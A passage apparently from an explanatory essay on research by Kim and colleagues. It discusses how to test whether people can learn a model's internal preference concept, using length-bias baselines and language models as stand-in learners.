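This test would expose a fluent but wrong description, because people who relied on it would predict badly. But people can also predict well without learning the concept, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose people are learning good_M, and Gemma prefers the longer of two answers in 80% of pairs. Someone who learned only "longer is better" would be right 80% of the time, and someone who ignored the lesson and followed their own taste might also do well. The most informative pairs are those in which Gemma prefers the shorter answer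 or disagrees with most people. Comparing the learners with a group that studied examples of a different concept would show how much the lesson helped.

Kim and colleagues propose the test but report no results from it. They note that studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat, and suggest using language models as stand-ins while researchers develop their methods. But a model may learn a concept that people can't. Gemma and Gemini both shortened their answers when asked for "a lack answer", so the test might succeed when one teaches the other that word, even if no person could learn it from the same lesson.
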